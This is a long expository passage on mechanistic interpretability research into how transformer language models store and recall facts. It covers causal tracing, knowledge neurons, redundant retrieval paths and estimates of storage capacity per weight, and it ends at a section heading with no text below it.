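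They also found that a typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron's value. The experiment therefore supports describing MLP layers as a table, but not the idea that each fact has one entry. Most of the patterns also weren't facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes MLP layers as a table.

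### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point in the computation at which a fact appears. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that compares a prompt with a damaged copy of itself. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is:

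1. Run the model normally, record every activation, and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal variation in such vectors. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but put back the original activation at one token position in one layer. Let the later layers compute from there, and see how much of the lost probability returns.
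4. Do this for every position and layer.

The recovery in step 3 is the activation's indirect effect:

IE = P(answer, one activation restored) − P(answer, damaged)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues had expected large effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the answer has to be present, but not in the middle layers at a word well before the answer. At that subject token, restoring an MLP layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention layer's output.

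To see what the MLP layers contribute, the researchers then restored a vector at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their damaged values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, so its earlier effect must have depended on MLP layers further up. Restoring a vector in the higher layers still worked, presumably because it already contained those MLP layers' contributions. Holding the attention outputs at their damaged values made no comparable difference.

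Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also revised the key-value account, treating the pattern of activation across all of a layer's neurons as the key and the vector that the output weights produce from it as the value, so a fact does not need its own neuron. They then tested this by editing the weights.

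Causal tracing measures activations, so it shows where the information appears in the computation, but not which weights supplied it. Like other forms of activation patching, it also can't detect what is the same in both runs, which here includes anything the model works out from the relation alone.

### Evidence for the three stages

Only attention heads move information between positions, so researchers can find out when it moves by blocking them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. In a band of neighbouring layers, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions.

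Blocking the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does, whichever comes first in the sentence. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports the same order in four model architectures and eight kinds of prompt, some about grammar instead of facts.

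Next, Geva and colleagues examined the vector at the last token of the subject. They used the logit lens to turn it into a ranking of words and measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose from layer to layer and reached nearly 50 percent. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off the early MLP layers at that position, ten at a time, reduced the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

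This is good evidence that MLP layers add material related to the subject, but that material isn't necessarily true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A later study, *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), made a stricter comparison on newer models. It found that the MLP outputs favour a subject's own attributes over those of other subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

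To study the last stage, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer added at the final position. In 68 percent of prompts, at least one attention layer's contribution had the model's eventual answer as its top word. MLP layers did this in 31 percent. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layers were not simply copying the most prominent word from it.

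Attention heads also seem to store some facts. When attention supplied the answer, the weights of some head linked a token of the subject directly to that answer in 30 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. So the idea that MLP layers store facts and attention only moves them is not quite right, even for the models it was based on.

Word order also complicates this account. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model processes "Merkel" before "mother tongue". At that point the prompt hasn't specified an attribute, so it makes sense for the model to add many. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", attention heads at "Merkel" can already attend to "mother tongue", and the model could in principle look up only the language. When the relation ("mother tongue") comes after the subject, the model can also look up attributes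 at the relation's tokens and at the end of the prompt, according to work reviewed in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). The paper calls the process redundant because some layers duplicate the work of others.

### An answer that several parts add up to

On the three-stage account, attention heads at the last position use the relation to select the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found less selection than this account implies. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, using direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component raises or lowers the score of each word. This is possible because the components' outputs add up in the residual stream and the final step is nearly linear. For an attention head, researchers can also split the effect by the token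 the information came from.

They found four kinds of contribution:

- **Subject heads** read the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One still adds "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** read the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a whole range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
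- **Mixed heads** do both at once.
- **MLP layers** at the last position also raise many answers that fit the relation.

The correct answer gets the highest score because these contributions overlap on it. Suppose that subject heads add 2 points each to "German", "Berlin" and "chancellor", and relation heads add 2 points each to "German", "French" and "Russian". Either group alone would leave a three-way tie, but together they give "German" 4 points and each of the other words 2. If these were the only possible words, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities would give "German" 65 percent and each of the others about 9 percent.

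This explains why the runners-up in a model's predictions tend to be other facts about the subject, or answers that would suit a different subject. It also helps explain what causal tracing misses, since relation heads do the same thing whether or not noise has hidden the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, performance did not drop on average. But preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

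Models seem to recall facts that change over time in a similar way. When asked who held an office in a given year, a model has to choose among several correct associations. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identifies two routes by which the date affects the answer in four open models. On one, the date changes the vector at the subject's last token to fit the year in question. On the other, the last position reads the date directly, and MLP layers there turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models use both routes for most questions, and the effects add up.

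Researchers have tried to isolate everything a model needs to recall one kind of fact. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues tried removing the connections between GPT-2 Medium's components one at a time and kept only those whose removal made the answer worse. For one relation, a person's native language (the relation in the Merkel prompt), the resulting circuit had 92 connections. When tested on people who weren't used to build it, the circuit ranked the right language among its top ten words 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the full model.

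Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit does better because the rest of the model adds noise. But ten guesses is generous for a question about languages. A circuit made mostly of relation heads could score well by listing common languages for everyone, so the result does not show that the 92 connections include the lookup of the individual person. Other circuits did worse. For example, on the colour of the inside of a fruit, the full model scored 93 percent and the circuit scored 13 percent.

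### Relations that a single table can decode

If the vector at "Merkel" contains her attributes, the model still has to turn that vector into the word "German". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated this is. They tried to replace everything the model does between the subject's vector, s, in a middle layer and the final vector, o, from which it reads the answer, with

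o ≈ β W s + b

W is a table of numbers and b is a vector. Each relation has its own W and b, which are the same for every subject. W is an average of derivatives, like the table in the Jacobian lens, but taken over eight examples of a single relation. W tends to underestimate changes, and the constant β corrects for this.

The tests covered 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J. For almost half of them, the formula gave the same next word as the full model more than 60 percent of the time. It worked much worse on a subject's initial vector, before the early layers had processed it, so the attributes must enter the vector in those layers, as the three-stage account predicts.

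The formula also works in reverse. To make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, the researchers used W to calculate what to add to his vector to change "trumpet" to "guitar". Such changes generally worked for the same relations for which the formula predicted the model's output well. For these relations, the formula comes close to the short, shared procedure that a compact explanation of recall would need. However, the table summarises what many layers do and does not identify the heads or neurons that do it.

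Every linear method did poorly on some other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its predictions more than 6 percent of the time. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly, so the model may need several layers to produce them. The model may therefore need a different mechanism to recall a company's chief executive than to recall a musician's instrument, a difference that isn't apparent from the prompts alone.

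A linear formula gives an answer for any vector, including one that represents a person who does not exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, therefore expected models to invent answers more often for linear relations. They asked four models about made-up people and things, using 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often a model invented an answer instead of declining to answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The sample of relations is small, and linear relations may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having fewer possible answers to guess from.

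### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model that always produces its best guess will make things up, so developers train chat models to decline to answer when they lack the information. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. When the prompt was plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball", but when a user asked the same question in a conversation, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

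The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" are active at the start of any conversation with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "basketball".

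Interventions mostly supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

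The same circuit can also explain a mistake. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So recognising a name can switch off the default refusal even when the model lacks the fact it was asked for. If the circuit works the same way for Angela Merkel, a question about an obscure detail of her life would be more likely to get a wrong answer than the same question about someone the model does not recognise.

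Other models also represent how familiar a name is. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a signal inside a model that separated invented names from real ones, and obscure real names from common ones, almost perfectly. But the direction that carried this signal was not the one that controlled whether the model invented an answer. A developer could use the signal to warn users, but could not assume that strengthening it would make the model more honest.

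### Do other model families recall facts the same way?

Much of the standard account comes from experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring activations again pointed to early MLP layers at the last token of the subject. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, it pointed to early attention layers.

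Their other tests did not agree. They took the single layer in which the restoration effect was most concentrated, held its output at its damaged value, and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention layer held | MLP layer held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |

On this test, Qwen looks like the other models. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route when only one layer is switched off. So they switched off several layers at a time and counted how many words related to the subject the model still produced. For Qwen, switching off early attention layers caused a large drop, which they take as evidence that Qwen stores many of its facts there. But LLaMA 3.2 3B behaved like Qwen on this second test, while LLaMA 3.1 8B behaved like GPT,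 so a model's family doesn't reliably predict its result.

The drop could also occur because early attention heads have to combine "Angela" with "Merkel" before an MLP layer can look up the person. Switching those heads off would then remove the attributes even if the MLP layers held every fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar division of labour in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of always writing the next one. Restoring the first attention layer alone gave an effect of 0.24, restoring the next eight MLP layers alone gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. These results fit a lookup in the MLP layers that depends on what attention has already gathered. This dependence does not explain why early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2, and Choe and colleagues have not found the cause.

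### Separating the request from the answer

An activation can affect the answer because it contains the fact, or because later layers use it to select which fact to retrieve. Causal tracing does not distinguish the two. In September 2026, Wei, Fang and colleagues tried to separate them in *From Parameters to Answers*, mainly using a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights and 36 layers. They asked which continent a country is in and recorded the activation vector at the end of the question.

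The researchers used six countries to find the directions in the vector that distinguish Africa, Asia and Europe. They then took the difference between the vectors for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the part that lay along those directions. They also removed a part that another task had linked to choosing between two items in a prompt. The remaining direction distinguishes a request about Kenya from one about China but, as far as they could measure, contains no information about continents.

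This direction identified the requested country in every layer for all 96 test questions. But removing or reversing it did more damage than a random change of the same size only from layer 28 onwards. The information was therefore readable many layers before it had a detectable effect on the answer. This is an especially clear example of the usual warning about probes, that finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

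The continent emerged gradually. The vector was closer to the correct continent than to the other country's continent for 70 percent of questions at layer 21, 97 percent at layer 28, and all of them by layer 33. Retrieval and use overlap, so the three-stage sequence is a simplification, at least for this model.

The effects were modest. Reversing the direction at layer 32 changed the preferred answer for 15 of the 96 questions, and removing it changed none. Replacing the whole vector with the one from the other question changed all 96, so most of what determined the answer lay outside the direction Wei and colleagues isolated. In related tests with two countries in each question, Gemma showed a partly similar overlap, but Llama had no sustained range of layers in which the request direction mattered.

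### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A model can hold a fact and still write something else. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model almost always repeated the falsehood, and its top prediction was the true answer only 2 percent of the time. When the researchers applied their formula for the relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54 percent of the time, so the model had often retrieved the right answer without using it.

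Also in September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied this conflict in 31 models from four families. Each prompt made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about the same fact. Larger models tended to rely more on what they had memorised, though the families differed widely. In every family, the true and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

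Whether a model gave the memorised answer or the false one depended heavily on details that should not matter. Changing only the wording of the question could shift how often a model gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more. In Pythia-2.8b, the model that Chughtai and colleagues had analysed, the false answer beat the memorised one 29 percent of the time when the question came straight after the false statement, and 93 percent of the time when about 128 tokens of text on plant cells separated the two. In other model families, the same kind of filler often had the opposite effect. The experiments on recall mostly use short, clean prompts that the model already completes correctly, and nothing in the standard account would have predicted that unrelated text could change which city a model names as the capital of Poland.

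## Is a fact stored in one place?

Experiments on recall show where a fact appears in a computation, but not which weights it came from. In the models that researchers have examined most closely, a fact such as the one linking Angela Merkel with German depends on several layers and usually many neurons, and the model can often reach the same answer by a second route. The fact is spread beyond a few neurons, but not so thinly that pointing to any one part of the network makes no sense.

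### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues made the best-known case that a fact is stored in a few neurons in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They studied Google's BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks in a sentence instead of writing the next word. The version they used has 12 layers and about 37,000 neurons.

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, by calculating how much the probability of "Dublin" grows as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. A neuron can score well just because it responds to the wording of the prompt, so they tried several wordings for each fact and kept only the neurons that scored well on many of them. This left about four neurons per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29 percent on average, and doubling their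 activations raised it by about 31 percent.

It is striking that only four neurons out of 37,000 have this effect, but the effect is smaller than the term "knowledge neuron" suggests. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 60 percent, a relative drop of 29 percent leaves it at about 43 percent, and "Dublin" could easily still be the most probable answer. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared more than one of their four neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Some of these neurons therefore seem to be tied more to the relation than to any particular country.

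Jingcheng Niu and colleagues raised a different objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They applied the same method to grammar, such as the rule that "this" goes with a singular noun and "these" with a plural one. The method picked out a few neurons for the rule, just as it had for facts. In both cases, switching the neurons off shifted the probabilities but usually did not change the model's first choice. They concluded that the neurons hold patterns of word use, and that such patterns do not amount to knowledge.

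The grammar result weakens the inference Dai and colleagues made, though it doesn't prove that the neurons hold no facts, since a model could keep both facts and grammar in its neurons. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely near the word "Ireland" would pass their test whether or not the model used it to represent what a capital is. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask the model questions that depend on the fact but have a different answer, such as which river runs through the capital of Ireland.

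### An attempt to explain the lookup

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up one kind of fact, as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition. Nanda also worked on the new project, called Fact Finding. The team chose the sports that athletes play and studied Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could name the right sport for many athletes. The researchers collected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. This threshold was meant to limit lucky guesses, though a few may have remained.

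Athletes suited the purpose because neither half of a name is usually enough to identify the sport. Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model has to recognise the combination, and it can't do that by adding up evidence from each half. Suppose two players with the first names A and B and the surnames X and Y, AX and BY, play baseball, while AY and BX play basketball. If each name contributed a fixed number of points in favour of baseball, AX and BY together would have the same total as AY and BX together, because both pairs contain the same four names. But the first total has to be positive and the second negative. Some part of the model must therefore respond to the combination of names, which is possible because each neuron's output is a nonlinear function of its input.

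The team found a circuit with the same three stages as the standard account of recall:

1. The first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. For names of two tokens, this is close to simple addition of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. "Duncan" has a different vector in each role, so the model can tell the first name from the surname.
2. The next five MLP layers turn this sum into a vector that represents the athlete, including the sport.
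3. Attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

The evidence for the first and last stages is very good. The team used a simple three-way classifier in place of everything the model does with the athlete's vector from layer 16 onwards, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. It started at 100 because the team had picked athletes the model knew. They built the classifier directly from the weights of the head in layer 16, without training it on examples.

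For the middle stage, the team removed the attention heads in every layer after the first two and gave the model only the athlete's name. The circuit still reached 94 percent accuracy when it included enough MLP layers, and 85 percent with just the five. Guessing would give about 33 percent. The model therefore looks up an athlete's sport when it reads the name, whether or not anyone has asked about sport.

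By this point the team had narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers. It knew what went into them and could read what came out, but it still had to explain how the about 51,000 neurons in those layers turned the input into the output.

The team's other posts on the project describe two hypotheses. In the simpler one, each neuron independently detects certain names and adds their sport directly to the residual stream, with all the layers working in parallel. The other borrows the idea of hashing from computer programming. The earlier layers would convert each name into an arbitrary code, so that similar names no longer looked similar, and the later layers would match the codes to sports.

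Neither hypothesis held in its pure form. Neurons in later layers depended on the output of earlier layers, so the lookup is not a single step. The team also found no clean division between layers that scramble and layers that look up. Instead, the circuit's accuracy rose fairly steadily as it included more MLP layers.

The team ended its search without finding a neuron-level explanation, and came to doubt that one existed. Names and sports are paired largely arbitrarily, so a network that has memorised the list only needs to output the right sport. Training does not require the network's intermediate values to represent anything a person would recognise. The team suggested that it may be enough to understand the lookup's inputs and outputs, and to treat the steps between them as a table.

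This is a good reason not to expect a short explanation, but the intermediate values could still be meaningful. A model has to store many facts about the same people. A vector that already represents "American athlete" halfway through the lookup would help with questions about both nationality and sport, so training may well favour some meaningful steps even when the final facts are arbitrary.

### How many layers does one fact need?

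The Fact Finding circuit groups five MLP layers into one block. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, published in June 2026, Hail Hochman, Natalie Shapira and Yoav Goldberg examined which layers a model needs to retrieve a single fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token, and they intervened only at the tokens that name the subject.

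Their first intervention, locking, freezes the subject's vectors at a chosen layer, so that every later layer uses those same vectors. If the model still answers correctly, further processing of the subject was unnecessary. The earliest layer at which this works marks the end of the path.

The second intervention, isolating, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough for the model to answer correctly. The subject's vectors pass only through those layers, and each layer's output goes directly to the next one in the set. At the skipped layers, the model uses vectors from a prompt about someone else. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", these could come from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If a skipped layer was needed, the model should fail to answer "German" and may answer "English" instead.

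A search then looks for a path with as few layers as possible. In the paper's illustration, locking shows that the model has finished processing Merkel's name by layer 9. The search starts from the vectors for her name before any layer has processed them, and skips as far ahead as it can. Skipping to layer 4 gives "German" but skipping to layer 5 gives "English", so the search goes to layer 4, then to layer 8, and so on until the subject's vectors are sufficient. The search also looks for a second path, which can end later in the network.

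| Average over 2,000 facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Layer where first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer where second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the starting vectors as one step, and the layers are numbered from zero. On average, then, Llama needs about five of its first five or six layers to process a subject, and Qwen needs about seven of its first nine. Two thirds of Llama's first paths skip no layers, so the title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than Llama.

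Hochman and colleagues conclude that a model stores a fact across several layers that have to work together. They call the usual view, that specific MLP layers store facts, "simplistic and misleading".

The results rule out a lookup that happens entirely in one layer, at least for most of these facts. They are weaker evidence about where a fact is stored. According to the paper, a layer can be necessary because it supplies part of the fact, prepares the subject's vector for another layer, or converts the result into a form that later layers can read. In Pythia, the first two layers did little more than put the athlete's name together, but the sport could not be found without them. If five layers are necessary, the model could therefore store the fact in five places, or in one or two places with several steps of preparation.

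The method also treats each layer's attention heads and MLP as a single unit. It therefore can't show whether the MLPs hold the fact, or how many neurons store the part of the fact that sits in one layer.

#### What the finished vector leaves out

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the subject's vector at the end of the path contains everything the model needs to answer. They gave that vector to all the later layers and replaced the subject's vectors in the earlier layers with another subject's. Llama answered incorrectly in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56 percent.

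For about half the facts, then, information from the subject's vector also has to reach the rest of the prompt at some earlier stage. In about 15 percent of all paths, this had to happen as early as the first layer, which surprised the researchers because they did not expect the model to have computed the attribute by then. Perhaps part of the name reaches the later tokens at that layer, and some of the lookup happens at their positions.

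The model also does not seem to identify the subject before it starts to look up facts, at least not in a form that researchers can read. Using a technique that prompts the model to write out the name a vector represents, researchers recovered the full name somewhere along only 12.9 percent of Llama's first paths and 9.1 percent of Qwen's. Putting the relation before or after the subject made no consistent difference, although few prompts put it after.

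### Second routes and backup components

Four out of five facts had a second path that worked. It was longer than the first and used deeper layers, though the two can share layers. The researchers also joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other. For about a third of the facts in each model, at least one of these hybrids gave the right answer, so these facts have more working paths than the two the search found.

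Earlier studies had found that when one part of a language model is disrupted, another can compensate. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" in the smallest version of GPT-2, which took over copying a name when the heads that normally did it were disrupted. The next year, Tom McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found that when they switched off one attention layer during factual recall, a later layer often made up for some of the loss. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been the obvious explanation.

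That earlier work on recall mainly concerned the end of the prompt, where the model assembles its answer. The second paths show similar redundancy at the subject, where the model retrieves information.

Because of this redundancy, ablations tend to miss any component that has a good substitute. The redundancy may also help explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing finds it.

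The researchers say they don't know whether a model normally uses the deeper layers that form the second paths, or whether those layers are remnants of training. The experiment shows that the layers can take over when the first path is unavailable.

The search also has limits that probably make it undercount the paths. It always takes the largest skip that works and never goes back to try a smaller one, and it looked for only two kinds of endpoint.

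The vectors from other subjects could also have distorted the results by feeding the model false information. To check, the researchers repeated the search without them and gave the skipped layers the subject's own vector from the last layer on the path. The path lengths hardly changed (5.88 instead of 5.91 for Llama's first paths), but Llama's second paths now ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The number of steps therefore seems to be a real property of the task, although where the second path runs depends partly on how the search is done.

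### When the components for a fact form

If a model stored each fact in one place, we might expect that place to stay the same once the model had learned the fact. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) checked for this in OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. They tested 40 copies, saved after 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and the finished model, which was trained on about 2.7 trillion. Their 160 facts covered ten relations, such as a country's capital and a film's director.

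The model learned facts about places sooner than the names of people. It reached 80 percent accuracy on a mostly geographical group of relations after about 104 billion training tokens, and on the names of authors, directors and chief executives after about 293 billion. The right name was often among its top ten guesses before it came first. Hakimi and colleagues think people are harder because the training text contains many more well-known people than well-known places, so the model has more candidates to tell apart.

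For each answer, the researchers traced back through the network to find the attention heads and MLP layers whose contribution passed a threshold. Early in training, most of the active heads were general ones that contributed throughout the sentence, and specialised heads came later. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The number that contributed to particular facts, rather than to a whole relation, rose from 11 to 99.

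These fact-specific heads often lost or changed their roles during training. From one saved copy of the model to the next, usually about 21 billion tokens later, a general head had a 95 percent chance of keeping its role, while a fact-specific head had only a 48 percent chance. The fact-specific head had a 29 percent chance of dropping out and a 21 percent chance of taking on a whole relation. Accuracy stayed high throughout, so the model kept its answers even though the heads that helped deliver them kept changing.

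Some of this turnover may come from the threshold, because a head that drops from just above it to just below counts as having lost its role. Hakimi and colleagues report that moderate changes to the threshold did not alter the overall trends, but they did not switch heads off to confirm that each one mattered.

The MLP layers looked much steadier than the attention heads. All 32 contributed throughout, mostly in a general role, and a number of them shifted towards particular relations at about the time accuracy passed 80 percent. But the researchers counted each MLP layer, with its thousands of neurons, as one component, which they point out makes it likely to look general. Their method would not detect a fact moving from one set of neurons to another in the same layer, so the results don't establish that the MLP layers store facts stably while the heads that retrieve them change.

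### Can a distributed fact still be readable?

A fact can be spread over many neurons in two different ways, and being spread out doesn't necessarily make it unreadable. Suppose that 30 neurons each add 0.2 points to "German" as Merkel's mother tongue, while the rest of the model favours "French" by 2 points. "German" ends up 4 points ahead, and switching off one of the 30 neurons only reduces its lead to 3.8. If nothing compensates, a researcher has to switch off 21 of them to change the answer, so no single neuron holds the fact.

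All 30 neurons might still have sensible labels, such as "German", "Berlin" and "languages of Europe". The explanation would then be long but easy to follow. Alternatively, each neuron might add something that means nothing by itself, and only the sum would represent "German". The number of neurons that must be disabled before the model loses the fact would be the same in both cases, so researchers also have to look at what each neuron adds.

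In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, the Anthropic researchers who translated neurons' output vectors into words, switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depended on and used their translations to see what those neurons represented. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which agrees with the earlier evidence that facts aren't stored in a handful of knowledge neurons. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Like Hochman and colleagues, Shone and Dunlap describe a fact as reaching the answer through several paths, but they find that people can interpret those paths.

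This is the best evidence so far that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Its strength depends on how loosely one interprets "related". Germany, Berlin, chancellors, physics and the Cold War all have something to do with Angela Merkel, and a generous judge could connect many more neurons with her. A harder test would be to show someone the neurons' labels without the prompt and see whether they could work out which fact the model was recalling.

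Work on other tasks points the same way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. They also found small sets of neurons for individual steps in prompts like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such as getting from a city to its state. A hundred neurons is far too many for the original idea of a knowledge neuron, but few enough for a person to examine.

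These results seem to conflict with those of Google DeepMind's team, which found no readable account of the neurons that look up an athlete's sport. This may be partly because the findings concern different stages of the process. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, for instance, is in layer 28 of a model with 32 layers. According to Hochman and colleagues' figures for the same family of model, the early layers usually finish processing the subject well before that. The DeepMind team was trying to explain the earlier step, in which a particular combination of names leads to a particular sport.

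A neuron's output can be easy to interpret without showing why a particular name activates it. A neuron that adds "German" is useful for every German speaker in the model's training data, so its label contains nothing specific to Merkel. The model links her to German because her name, after several layers of processing, activates that neuron and others like it, while Bill Gates's name does not. This depends on how the neurons' input weights match the vectors that earlier layers have built. The DeepMind team could not explain five layers of such matches, even for a choice between three sports.

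## How can the weights hold more facts than there are neurons?

Nobody has a complete list of the facts in a commercial language model's training text, so nobody can count how many the model has stored. Researchers instead train small models on made-up facts, so that they know every fact a model could have learned and how often it appeared. These experiments suggest that an ordinary open model has room for hundreds of facts per neuron. Theorists have worked out several ways to store that many, but it is much less clear which of them trained language models use.

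### How much information fits in one weight

For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random date of birth, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 subjects and one of 263 employers. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so a choice among 200 cities takes about 7.6 bits. A whole biography comes to about 48 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording between descriptions of the same person but counted only the information in the facts.

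They used the probabilities a model gave to the right names, dates and places to calculate how many bits it had learned. Models of very different sizes and shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per weight if each person had appeared 1,000 times in training. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce this, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per weight.

When each person appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was also junk, in this case biographies of people who rarely reappeared, the models stored only about one twentieth as much useful information. Marking the useful texts with the name of their source recovered much of the loss.

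When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with no MLP layers also reached about 2 bits per weight. At 100 appearances, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by more than a third. These results complicate the view that MLP layers are where facts are kept, because attention heads can store them about as densely, though they seem to need more repetition.

John Morris and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern, so a model can beat chance only by memorising them. They then measured how much shorter the strings became when a program compressed them using the model's probabilities. The total reduction grew as they added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each weight in the model.

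The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues measured how much raw text a model can memorise, whether or not it could use any of it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model learns about people from varied descriptions, which is closer to what we usually mean by knowing a fact. Neither figure comes from a commercial model. Such a model probably achieves less than 2 bits per weight, because web text mentions many facts only a few times, among a great deal of junk.

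### Seven hundred facts per neuron

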